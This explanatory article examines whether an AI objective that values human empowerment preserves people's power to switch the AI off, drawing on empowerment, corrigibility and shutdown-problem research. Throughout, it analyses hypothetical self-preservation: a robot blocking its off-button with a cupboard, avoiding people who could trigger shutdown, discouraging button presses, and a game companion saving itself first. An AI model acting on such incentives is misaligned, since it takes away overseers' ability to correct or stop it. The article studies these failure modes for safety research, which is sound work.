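# Whether valuing human empowerment protects people's power to switch off an AI

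## Empowerment and the off-switch question

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens to it afterwards. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is expressed in bits. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire devised it in 2005 as an all-purpose drive, so that an agent with no particular task could still prefer situations that leave it more options. A machine that is off cannot act and so has no empowerment, which gives a machine that values its own empowerment a reason to stay on. Later work added other people's options to the agent's own. Valuing a person's empowerment as well, including the person's power to switch the machine off, might or might not cancel the machine's reason to stay on.

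For example, a household robot might work for one person, who can cut its power with a button on the kitchen wall. The robot ranks its possible actions by a score, which is the person's empowerment plus its own over the next few hours. While rearranging the kitchen, it can put a tall cupboard in one of two places, which are equally good except that one covers the button. If the button stays within reach, the person might press it, and the robot's part of the score would then fall to zero. Covering the button prevents this but also removes one of the person's options. The two parts of the score may therefore favor different places, and the description so far does not determine which effect is larger.

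Researchers have tried giving game characters an objective close to the one in this example. The computer scientist Christoph Salge explained the thinking behind it in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment sounds like the self-interested machine that writers on AI risk fear, so he asked what would happen if it "also looked out for the empowerment of another". Salge and Polani (2017) developed this idea into a proposal for robots that live and work among people in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*.

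### Control in bits

The original definition, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), borrows the picture of a sender, a noisy line and a receiver. The sender is the agent, the message is a sequence of n actions, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor n time steps later. Suppose the agent could pick any sequence it liked. How much information about its choice could show up in the sensor reading at the end? The most that could is its empowerment:

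E = max I(A ; S), with the maximum over all distributions p(a)

Here A is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor state after the last of them, and p(a) assigns a probability to each possible sequence. I(A ; S) is the mutual information between A and S, the average number of bits the sensor reading reveals about the actions. Information theorists call the maximum of I(A ; S) over all choices of p(a) the channel capacity. It depends only on how the world turns actions into sensor readings, and it is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses.

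Mutual information, I(A ; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), measures how much knowing the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. H(S) is the uncertainty before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The score is therefore high only when different actions reliably lead to different readings.

In a world without chance the formula becomes very simple, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, show. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. If the household robot can reach any of eight rooms in the time allowed, and can tell them apart, it gives each room a probability of 1/8 and gets

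E = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A second route to the same room adds no empowerment. Locking four of the eight rooms leaves 2 bits, and locking all but one leaves 0. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one option to two adds one bit, the same as going from 500 to 1,000.

Capacity is lower when chance affects the outcome. If the robot can reach either of two rooms without fail, the capacity is 1 bit. If it ends up in the wrong room a tenth of the time, whichever it aims for, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. At half the time, the capacity is zero, because the robot's choice doesn't affect where it ends up. For more complicated cases, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a probability distribution over the actions and adjusts it step by step towards the best one.

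### What the number leaves out, and what it depends on

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent that maximises its empowerment may prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff, because jumping off is one more option, but it will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. The agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and moves to the one with the most. The distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum in each calculation does not indicate how the agent will behave.

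Not all recent work keeps to this distinction. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates "potential" empowerment, the quantity defined in 2005, from "effective" empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving actually has. In its example, a hiker who stays at the peak keeps every trail open, which corresponds to potential empowerment, while walking down a trail corresponds to effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the relevant kind for an off-switch, because a person who leaves the button alone for ten years has still had the option of pressing it throughout.

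Someone also has to choose how far ahead the calculation looks. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, put an agent on an endless square grid where it could step in four directions or stay put. It could reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment from the same position was 2.3, 3.7 or 5.9 bits depending on the horizon. Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the method. They write that a robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but would miss anything that costs a person some freedom now and brings more later, as environmental laws do. Similarly, if the person is a minute's walk from the kitchen button, a calculation that looks ten seconds ahead leaves the button out.

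Ji and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time. Its average length depends on a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The average look-ahead is nine steps at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Ji and colleagues also let the agent react to events along the way, whereas the original formula has it fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. This matters for off-switches because people mostly use them in response to something the machine has just done, which a sequence chosen beforehand cannot represent.

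The result also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to their grid that the agent could push. When the sensor registered the box's position, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.8 bits near the box. When it did not, empowerment stayed at 5.9 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent could still push it. Similarly, Salge and Polani point out that the choice of which human senses to include in a robot's model of a person determines which human abilities the robot will protect. If the modelled person cannot perceive whether the robot is running, or any effect of its running, a button that stops the robot adds nothing to that person's empowerment.

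### Three quantities and one sum

With two agents in the house, there are more channels to measure. Salge and Polani choose three, each meant to serve roughly the same purpose as one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot keeps itself in working order |
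| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and keeps out of the way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays where the person can influence it, and responds reliably |

The robot makes the choices in all three rows. To raise human empowerment, it needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and the values it computes are only as good as that model. Salge and Polani tested the three quantities in small simulations of a robot moving around a person, and they present the simulations as proofs of principle.

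Transfer empowerment can arise in two ways. The person may act on the world directly, such as by pushing a chair into the robot's path. Or the robot may respond consistently to a gesture it sees, which lets the person learn to steer it. If the person can sense everything that the robot senses, transfer empowerment is already part of human empowerment. Salge and Polani keep the two separate because they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

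They also have a reason for measuring transfer from the human to the robot. If one agent has all the control over a shared feature of the world, the other has none, so rewarding a robot for its influence over what the human perceives would give it an incentive to take control away from the human. Whether the robot is running is such a shared feature.

One way to combine the quantities is a strict ranking, with human empowerment first and the others as tie-breakers. Salge and Polani argue against it on practical grounds. Some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always on offer, so real ties would hardly ever occur and the lower-ranked quantities would never affect a decision. The alternative is a weighted sum:

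score = w_H × (human empowerment) + w_R × (robot empowerment) + w_T × (transfer empowerment)

Salge and Polani describe this sum in words. A year earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had written out a version for a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. After some experimentation, they settled on weights of 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own and 0.3 for transfer. Transfer in their game ran from companion to player, the direction Salge and Polani later advised against.

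Only the ratios between the weights matter, since dividing all of them by the same positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The human term is the part of the score that counts the person's empowerment, and the self-term is the part that counts the robot's own. The self-weight, r = w_R / w_H, is the self-term's weight divided by the human term's. The game companion had an r of 0.4. The kitchen robot, which weights the two terms equally and leaves out transfer, has an r of 1. A machine with an r of 0 does not value its own empowerment as an end in itself.

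### Pausing, shutting down and accepting correction

"Switching off" can mean a pause, which the human can undo, or a permanent shutdown, which they cannot. A person pauses the robot when they press the kitchen button, clear up a spill and turn the power on again. Wiping the robot's memory or scrapping the machine shuts it down permanently. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which measures human power by the goals people could attain instead of by channel capacity, models these as two buttons. The human can press the pause button and later release it, but can press the destroy button only once. After a pause, the person can still choose between a running robot and a stopped one. Permanent shutdown removes that choice, along with whatever the robot would have helped the person to do. A pause also reduces the self-term only for a stretch of time,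 while permanent shutdown removes the whole remaining future from it.

Leaving a button uncovered is also only part of what people want from a machine they may need to correct. The usual name for the whole disposition is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the word to an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. They list four minimum conditions:

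- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A robot that covers the button with a cupboard fails the last of these, even if it would have stopped immediately when told to. If it leaves the button clear but persuades the person that pressing it is dangerous, it fails the second. Soares and colleagues also require that the system have no incentive to get its own button pressed, since placing too much value on being switched off is also a fault.

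Researchers disagree about how strongly AI systems in general would resist shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from the common concern that many objectives give an AI an incentive to preserve itself, and considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing informal and formal presentations of the problem need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support claims of existential risk. It is easier to judge whether a machine with a self-term would have a reason to resist shutdown, because its designers have put a motive for staying on into the objective.

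Soares and colleagues distrust designs that add a second term to offset such a motive. They discuss explicit penalties for deception or for blocking the button, and object that the system would still have its reason to resist and would look for ways around the penalty. They would rather have a system in which the incentive never arises. A human-empowerment term is less exposed to this objection than a list of forbidden acts, since it values what the person can do by whatever means, but with a positive r it is still one term working against another. Heitzig and Potham are more hopeful, and expect corrigibility to follow from a single objective built on human power, without a separate rule.

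### Two parts of one question

The first part of the off-switch question is whether the human term gives the switch any positive value. It does only if the person's empowerment is higher with a working switch than without one. For that, pressing the switch must lead to some outcome that the person can perceive within the horizon and could not have brought about just as well by other means. The difference in empowerment, in bits, is the switch value, b.

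Even a positive b may be too small to outweigh what the self-term could lose if the switch stays in reach. That loss depends on the self-weight r, how likely the robot thinks a press is, how far ahead it looks, and whether a press would stop it temporarily or permanently. Leaving the switch in reach may also lower the human term. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would keep itself in working order for the person's sake, even without a self-term. If so, setting r to 0 would remove one reason to guard against the switch but leave another, which is that the person would lose the robot's help while it is off.

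## How an AI's own empowerment works against shutdown

By the definition of empowerment, a reachable off-switch could reduce the self-term to zero. The household robot with eight rooms in reach has 3 bits of empowerment until someone cuts the power. Its motors then stop responding, so every sequence of actions leaves it where it is. Only one state is reachable, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

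A switched-off robot's empowerment is still zero if its surroundings keep changing. Its camera might keep recording after the motors stop, and the pictures would change as people came and went. But those changes would not depend on the robot's actions, so H(S) and H(S | A) would be equal and the difference between them zero. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2014) describes a game like Pac-Man built on this basis. A player caught by the ghosts can still observe the board but can no longer move. The game has no special state for death and no penalty for it. A program that maximised a form of empowerment still ran from the ghosts, although it learned nothing about survival.

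Salge and colleagues equate the loss of all empowerment with the agent's death, and describe the resulting aversion to death as a natural drive. Designers would have to change the self-term to remove this aversion, because it doesn't come from a separate penalty that they could delete. Empowerment can't fall below zero, so a robot that is shut down loses only the empowerment it would otherwise have had. A robot locked in a cupboard with nothing to move or sense has zero empowerment, the same as one without power. So does a robot paused for longer than the horizon.

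To turn these values into behaviour, the robot needs to compare actions whose results are uncertain. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, use the expected empowerment of each action:

expected empowerment = sum over next states of (probability of the state × empowerment in that state)

Suppose the kitchen robot has 3 bits of empowerment while it is running, and its model gives a one-in-ten chance that the person will shut it down for good in the next step if the button is clear. The expected value of the self-term is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 bits if the robot leaves the button clear, and 3 bits if it covers the button. Covering the button therefore scores 0.3 bits higher on the self-term, before any weighting and before adding the human term.

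This pressure exists only where some action changes the chance of shutdown. Guckelsberger and Polani simulated three agents that had to keep consuming a shared resource to stay alive. When an agent's model predicted that every course of action led to death, all of its options scored the same, and it became indifferent between consuming and letting itself die. Likewise, if a robot saw no way to affect a coming shutdown, the self-term would give it no reason to try.

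### A robot that stops when people come close

Salge and Polani simulated a robot with a safety mechanism that turns it off whenever a person is within a fixed distance. They based the simulation on an earlier experiment in which a physical robot followed a person around a room while trying to keep its own empowerment high. That robot avoided a narrow passage because it would have had less freedom of movement there. Its model left out what the person might do, but the simulation includes the person.

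A robot and a person share a flat area with a few obstacles, and the robot senses only its own position. For each place the robot could stand, the program calculates the robot's empowerment using 2,000 random paths the person might take over the next three steps. The robot cannot act within the shutdown distance of the person, so its empowerment there is zero. Its empowerment is also low for some way beyond that distance, because the person might come closer within the three steps.

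Salge and Polani ran the calculation with two models of how the person moves. The second was more accurate and had the person heading toward the upper left. Although nothing else changed, the area of zero empowerment shifted with the predicted path, and the contrast between good and bad positions became sharper. With the better model, the robot could also stand nearer to the person with less loss of empowerment, as long as it stayed on the side the person was walking away from.

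The results are shaded maps without values in bits, so they show where the robot's empowerment falls but not by how much. The robot also has no way to disable the mechanism. A robot that moved toward the lighter areas would keep its distance from the person, and since the person's approach is what turns it off, it would be keeping away from its off-switch. Whether it would tamper with the switch if it could is outside the simulation. (The person's influence over the robot rises in the same area, which matters for the human term.)

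### Why unpredictable people cost more

People can lower the robot's empowerment without turning it off. In the earlier example, the robot ends up in the wrong one of two rooms half the time. Suppose this happens because a person turns it around. If the robot can't predict when the person will do this, it has zero bits of empowerment. If it can, it regains its full bit by setting off for the wrong room whenever the person is about to turn it around. The person interferes equally often in both cases, so the loss comes from the robot's inability to predict the interference.

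*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) proposed this effect as a reason for avoiding unpredictable agents. In the proximity simulation it adds to the effect of the shutdown zone, because the less the robot knows about where the person will go, the less it can control where it will be after three steps. Salge and Polani point out that the calculation treats a person who really is erratic the same as one whom the robot has not yet learned to predict. A new robot might therefore avoid everyone at first, including people who would never turn it off.

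The self-term doesn't inherently favor avoiding people. Someone who recharges or repairs the robot raises its future empowerment, which gives the robot a reason to stay close if its horizon is long enough to include the benefit. Without such a benefit, Salge and Polani expect a robot with only a self-term to drift away over time.

### The companion that had to trust the player

In the dungeon game that Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton built, the player has a weapon that works much like an off-switch for the companion. On each turn, the player, the companion or an enemy can move a step, shoot or do nothing, and a shot hits only targets within range in the direction the shooter is facing. The companion's model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The squares in front of the player therefore counted as dangerous in the model, and the companion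 tended to avoid them, which Guckelsberger and colleagues thought unnatural in a helper.

Suppose the player can move in four directions, shoot or do nothing, which makes six actions. If a shot would kill the companion, and the companion would otherwise have 3 bits of empowerment, then standing in the line of fire is worth 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 bits.

Guckelsberger and colleagues addressed this with a "trust" function, which drops a player action from the calculation if its probability of reducing the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero is above a threshold. In the example, the shot drops out, the other five actions share its probability, and the square is worth 3 bits again. Actions with a small chance of killing the companion stay in because they might greatly benefit the player. With this function, the companion was more willing to stand within range. Guckelsberger and colleagues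 consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

The function lowers the modelled chance of shutdown but leaves the value of shutdown at zero. The companion stays in the line of fire because its model does not include a fatal shot. If it did, the companion would have the same reason to move away as before. A robot built like this might leave the kitchen button clear, but only while it did not expect anyone to press it.

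This assumption is a weak basis for an off-switch. Salge and Polani describe it as treating the player as benevolent, which makes sense in the game because a player who wants help has little reason to shoot the helper. But a benevolent person may well switch off a household robot, for instance because it is about to flood the kitchen. A robot that assumed they wouldn't would be wrong in the situation the off-switch exists for.

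Experience could also give an AI more reason to guard against its off button. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that later versions learn how the player behaves. The agents in Guckelsberger and Polani's resource simulation already did something similar, shifting their predictions by 0.1 each time another agent did something unexpected. A household robot that learned this way would expect the button to be pressed more often after each press, so it would have the most reason to guard against the button in homes where people used it most.

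### Saving itself first

Guckelsberger and colleagues also tested what the companion does when two enemies threaten it and the player at once, using the weighted sum described earlier as the score. In one version, the companion was about to die, while the player would survive the next hit. The companion escaped first and let the player take the hit, then killed the player's attacker before it could kill the player. In the other version, the player had one health point left, and the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

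The companion's behaviour therefore depended on how much the player stood to lose. Under the original rules, a player at half health could do everything a healthy one could, so an injury didn't count at all until Guckelsberger and colleagues made a wounded character's actions fail more often. With that change, the player's life counted for more in the sum than the companion's life, which in turn counted for more than an injury to the player.

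Salge and Polani defend the companion's choice to let the player take the hit by arguing that a player may gladly give up a little health to keep a companion. But the companion only looked two turns ahead, so its score included little of that later benefit. The result is also hard to attribute to the term for the companion's own empowerment alone. A dead companion has neither empowerment of its own nor influence over what the player senses, so its death would have eliminated two of the three parts of the score, which together carried half the total weight. An objective can therefore favor self-preservation more strongly than the weight on the AI's own empowerment suggests.

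The version with the injury is more like the kitchen example, because a robot that covers the button takes away one of the person's options but leaves them alive and able to do nearly everything else.

### Self-preservation as an end and as a means

An AI without a self-term may also avoid shutdown. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes instrumental convergence, the tendency of optimal agents to acquire power across a wide range of objectives. A robot whose only goal is to finish the laundry has a reason to stay on, because it can't fold shirts while it is off. This reason is instrumental, since staying on is only a means to finishing the laundry. It ends when the laundry is done, and may end sooner if a second robot is ready to take over.

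Another machine's ability to fold shirts doesn't change the self-term, and neither does finishing the laundry, because the term counts only what this robot's actions can do to this robot's sensors. The robot also doesn't need to work out that being off would interfere with a plan. Salge and colleagues compare such drives to pain, which makes an animal pull away from a fire without considering how burns affect its chances of survival.

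The dungeon companion shows how an instrumental reason for self-preservation can turn into a non-instrumental one. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the companion a duty to secure its own existence so that it could support the player in the long term. They implemented this duty by giving the companion's own empowerment a weight in its score, and that weight applies whether or not the companion is useful to the player. Salge put the companion's first motivation simply as "It wants to stay alive" in an interview for *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website.

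Setting the self-weight r to 0 removes only the part of the pressure against shutdown that the designers built in.

### When the switch is too far away to count

A shutdown affects the self-term only if it happens within the horizon, and even then the effect depends on when it happens. Suppose an agent is again on the open grid of Klyubin and colleagues, with a horizon of five steps, and someone will switch it off at a known moment, after which it stays where it is.

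| Steps completed before the shutdown | Cells it could end up in | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 41 | 5.4 |
| 5 or more | 61 | 5.9 |

An immediate shutdown removes all 5.9 bits of the agent's empowerment. A shutdown after the fifth step removes none, because the formula counts every place where the agent could be at the end equally, even if it has just been switched off there.

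Anthony and colleagues ran into this problem in their Pac-Man-style game. With the standard empowerment measure, the player did not try to avoid the ghosts and was easily caught. Looking up to four steps ahead did not help, because being caught at the end of the sequence scored as well as being free. The researchers then added a second horizon that counted what the player could still do from each end state. Even one extra step made the player survive longer, and further steps helped more. The player ran from the ghosts once they came within its horizon.

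Most published examples look only a few steps ahead, largely because longer horizons take much more computation. With five actions per step, a ten-step horizon already involves nearly ten million sequences. If a person is a minute's walk from the off button and the robot looks ten seconds ahead, valuing its own empowerment gives the robot no reason to put a cupboard in front of the button. But once the person is within ten seconds of pressing it, the press falls within the robot's horizon, and the robot has a reason to get in the way.

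A longer horizon gives the robot that reason earlier, while it is still arranging the furniture. It may also make shutdown stand out more. Salge and colleagues note that if an agent looks far enough ahead in a small world, it can reach every position from every other, so all positions have the same empowerment and the measure no longer helps it choose between them. Being permanently off would still score zero, so in such a world the self-term could reward little besides staying on.

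## What the off-switch is worth in the human term

A robot that covers the kitchen button protects its self-term. How strongly the human term counts against this depends on the switch value, b, which is the number of bits of empowerment the person loses when the robot covers the button and nothing else changes.

The size of b depends on what the robot's model of the person contains. The three calculations below illustrate this for a world without chance, where empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

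### A switch the person cannot perceive

Suppose the person can walk to any of eight rooms, and the robot models them as sensing only which room they are in. They have 3 bits of empowerment. The modelled person can't sense whether the robot is running, so if the robot covers the button, they can still reach all eight rooms and have 3 bits, and b is 0.

Salge and Polani gave the person in their simulations this kind of sensor, which registers only the person's own position. In one simulation, a laser blocks the person's way, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed and let them pass. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, and lower when it stands right next to them and gets in their way. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. A switch that stopped the distant robot would add nothing to the person's empowerment, since they could walk to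 the same places either way.

The switch could still matter indirectly. If the robot kept stepping into the person's path, switching it off would let them reach more places, and a position sensor would register that.

Salge and Polani limited the sensors partly to keep human empowerment distinct from transfer empowerment, because a simulation can easily give every agent access to the whole world. As a result, the modelled person values only mobility, whereas one who could see might also value being able to reach different views. They suggest choosing sensors that match the capabilities worth preserving. For the off-switch, that means giving the person a sensor that detects whether the robot is on.

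The same problem arises when the human term counts goals. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person has what they want. They require every possible state to belong to at least one goal, but this does not guarantee that the switch adds anything to the human term. If every goal that includes a state with the robot on also includes the matching state with the robot off, the switch does not help the person attain any goal, and b is again 0.

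### A free choice adds one bit

Now suppose the person can also see whether the robot is on, and can be in any of the eight rooms with the robot either on or off. That makes 16 outcomes instead of eight, so the person has 4 bits with the button and 3 without it, and b is 1 bit. With 1,000 rooms, b would still be 1 bit, because a free on/off choice always doubles the number of outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham reach the same value by a different route. One of their axioms requires that when two parts of a situation do not affect each other, and each goal combines a goal from one part with a goal from the other, the person's total power is the sum of their power in the two parts. In their model of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the person has y bits of power from everything else while the robot is active, and x bits while it is not. Each working button adds one bit:

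| State of the robot | No button works | Only pause works | Both buttons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | y | y + 1 | y + 2 |
| Paused | – | x + 1 | x + 2 |
| Destroyed | x | – | – |

A button is therefore worth one bit, however much the person relies on the robot. But the axiom covers only parts that do not interact, and here they do, because pausing the robot changes the person's other power from y to x. Heitzig and Potham add the bits anyway and count the lost help only after someone has pressed the button.

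Whether this is reasonable depends on the kind of help. If the robot has put up a shelf, the person can switch it off and keep the shelf, so the two choices are independent. But if the robot is carrying the person upstairs, they cannot switch it off and still reach the top.

### When switching off removes the robot's help

In the third case, the person can reach 2^y outcomes with the robot on but only 2^x with it off, and can tell all of these outcomes apart. If the robot covers the button and stays on, only the first group remains. The switch value is then

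b = log₂(2^y + 2^x) − y = log₂(1 + 2^(−d)), where d = y − x.

The dependence gap, d, is the number of bits of power that the person loses when the robot is off. For a person who can reach 1,024 outcomes with the robot on, the values are:

| Dependence gap d (bits) | Outcomes with the robot off | Switch value b (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.044 |
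| 10 | 1 | 0.0014 |

Beyond about three bits, each further bit of dependence roughly halves b, so the switch can count for least when people depend on the robot most. For someone who barely needs the robot, the switch is worth nearly a full bit. For someone who can do almost nothing without it, the switch adds one outcome to a list of 1,024. They might care about that outcome more than all the others, for example when the robot is about to flood the kitchen, but empowerment counts every outcome equally.

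The robot uses its own estimate of d, so a robot that overestimates its own usefulness will undervalue the switch. If the true gap is 3 bits and the robot estimates it at 10, it will value the switch at less than a hundredth of the correct figure.

The formula also covers robots that get in the way. Suppose a running robot keeps the person in one room, but they could reach all eight rooms with the robot off. Then d is −3, and the switch increases the number of outcomes they can reach from one to nine, so it is worth about 3.2 bits. A human term can therefore value a switch highly when the robot is a hindrance, provided the robot's model represents it as one.

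Counting goals instead of measuring channel capacity would not remove the effect of dependence. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so mutually exclusive goals would give the values in the table. The difference between one bit and 0.0014 bits comes from whether the person can combine having the robot off with anything else they might want.

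The value also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. In the row for d = 3, the person can reach 128 outcomes with the robot off. If the model treats these as one outcome, "robot off", b falls from 0.17 to 0.0014 bits, although nothing about the house has changed. Heitzig and Potham warn of similar distortions when a list of goals includes many more variations of some goals than of others. One remedy they consider is to make each possible state of the world a goal, but someone still has to decide how detailed those states are. They list that decision among the places where "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking.

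### How transfer empowerment registers the switch

Transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can change what the robot senses, so it can reflect the off-switch even when the person's own sensors do not. Salge and Polani calculated it for the simulation in which the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. They used the person's possible movements as the actions and the robot's position as the sensor reading.

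Their map shows slightly higher transfer empowerment in a ring around the person, at the shutdown distance. A robot there stops if the person steps towards it and keeps moving if the person steps away, so where it ends up depends on what the person does. Farther out, the person cannot reach the robot within the three steps the calculation covers.

Suppose a robot is rolling down a corridor and will cover three squares in three steps. If the person can stop it before any step or let it run, it can end up on any of four squares, so transfer empowerment is 2 bits. If the robot was going to stand still anyway, stopping it does not change its position, and transfer empowerment is 0. A position sensor therefore detects use of the switch only when the robot would otherwise be moving. A sensor that reads whether the robot is running would detect it in both cases.

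### Control of a shared variable

The ring covers the area where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. Salge and Polani explain that the robot loses control of its position to the person there, which illustrates their more general point that control of a shared variable is a limited resource.

The kitchen robot is either on or off, so full control over that is worth one bit. While the button works, the person decides whether the robot is on a moment later. If the robot covers the button and can switch itself on and off, it has the full bit and the person has none.

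*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit. It defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and shows that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period has a ceiling. When two agents observe only each other's actions, the plasticity of one equals the empowerment of the other, so this also limits their combined empowerment. For example, if a person and a robot exchange yes-or-no signals ten times, the person's influence over the robot and the robot's influence over the person can add up to about ten bits at most.

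Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines whether the light is on. At the other end, the lever controls the light. As the mouse moves toward the second end, it gains control over the light but learns less from watching it.

Under the theorem, the person can gain influence without the robot losing any, because both kinds of influence can grow together below the ceiling. The two agents can also take turns. The theorem concerns signals that agents send each other, so it supports Salge and Polani's point about the off-switch only by analogy. In their simulation, though, the conflict is direct, because a robot that moves into the ring to raise transfer empowerment lowers its own empowerment.

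### Robots that respond

The person can also influence the robot through how it responds to them. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot moves in the same direction as the person whenever it has a clear line of sight to them. Transfer empowerment is then fairly high wherever the robot can see the person and is not shut down, because the robot's final position depends on which way the person walks. The person's movements therefore carry more information to the robot's position sensor. This extra influence would disappear if the robot ignored the person or responded at random.

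Salge and Polani expect people to build up a simple language of gestures from such consistent responses. Their second reason for measuring transfer from human to robot is that the robot can improve its own responses, whereas rewarding transfer from robot to human would put the burden of responding on the person.

The standard calculation of empowerment leaves out such responses because it is open-loop, meaning that every action is fixed in advance. The robot's turn at step three cannot depend on a gesture the person makes at step two. In Abel and colleagues' terms, an open-loop agent has zero plasticity. Salge and Polani could include the robot's imitation because it was a fixed rule of their simulated world. They acknowledge that the usual method cannot represent agents reacting to each other within the horizon and call for a closed-loop version, in which later actions can depend on what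 the agent has sensed.

The open-loop assumption also affects the person at the switch. Suppose a robot moves at random between the kitchen and the hall and is equally likely to be in either room at each step. The person can stop it at any of ten steps, and at the end they sense only which room it is in. If they have to choose the step in advance, the final room is random and the switch gives them 0 bits. If they can watch the robot and stop it when it is in the room they want, they fail only if it stays in the other room for all ten steps, so the switch gives them about 0.99 bits.

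Salge and colleagues originally expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, although they cited one example where it increased empowerment. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) found that feedback made a large difference when chance was involved. They trained agents to reach as many different places on a grid as they reliably could, while random pushes moved them off course. On the largest grid, which had four rooms, an agent that planned its moves in advance could reliably reach about 4.7 places (2.2 bits), while one that reacted to where it was could reach about 45.9 (5.5 bits).

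Another of their grids shows how the open-loop measure can rank places wrongly. A narrow corridor leads to an open square, where the safe moves depend on which cell the agent is in. An agent that watches its position can cross the square safely, but one that follows a fixed sequence of moves soon loses track of where it is and falls into a trap. The open-loop calculation therefore scores the corridor higher than the square. A robot that calculated a person's empowerment this way might keep them in the corridor.

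These experiments give a reason to expect an open-loop human term to undervalue a switch in an unpredictable house, although they involved neither people nor off-switches. In a world without chance, a fixed sequence of actions can reach every outcome that a reacting agent can, so the three values of b calculated earlier stay the same.

### Stopping and steering

Transfer empowerment rewards any influence the person has over the robot, not just the ability to stop it. In the simulation where the robot follows the person's movements, transfer empowerment is highest when the robot is at a distance from the person, outside the shutdown zone. A robot that maximised it would therefore stand where the person could steer it but not shut it down. The person could still make the robot halt by standing still, but only as long as it kept following their movements, whereas cutting the power doesn't depend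 on the robot's cooperation.

Salge and Polani also point out that the robot's response does not have to match the gesture. A robot that always speeds up when the person holds up a hand scores as well as one that always stops, as long as its other responses remain distinguishable.

Suppose a robot obeys five gestures, four for directions and one for stopping. If each leads to a different sensor reading, transfer empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Ignoring the stop gesture would reduce this to 2 bits. But if the robot responded to that gesture with some other distinct movement instead of stopping, transfer empowerment would stay at 2.3 bits. The more commands the robot obeys, the less the stop command adds. With 100 commands, losing one reduces transfer empowerment by about 0.015 bits.

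In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) show how a stop signal can nevertheless emerge. They trained a "speaker" program to guide a "listener" program to a target by sending it symbols. The listener could move in four directions or wait. In the hardest task, it also had to avoid obstacles and could not see the landmarks, one of which was the target. Some pairs were rewarded only for the task, and others also for transfer empowerment from speaker to listener.

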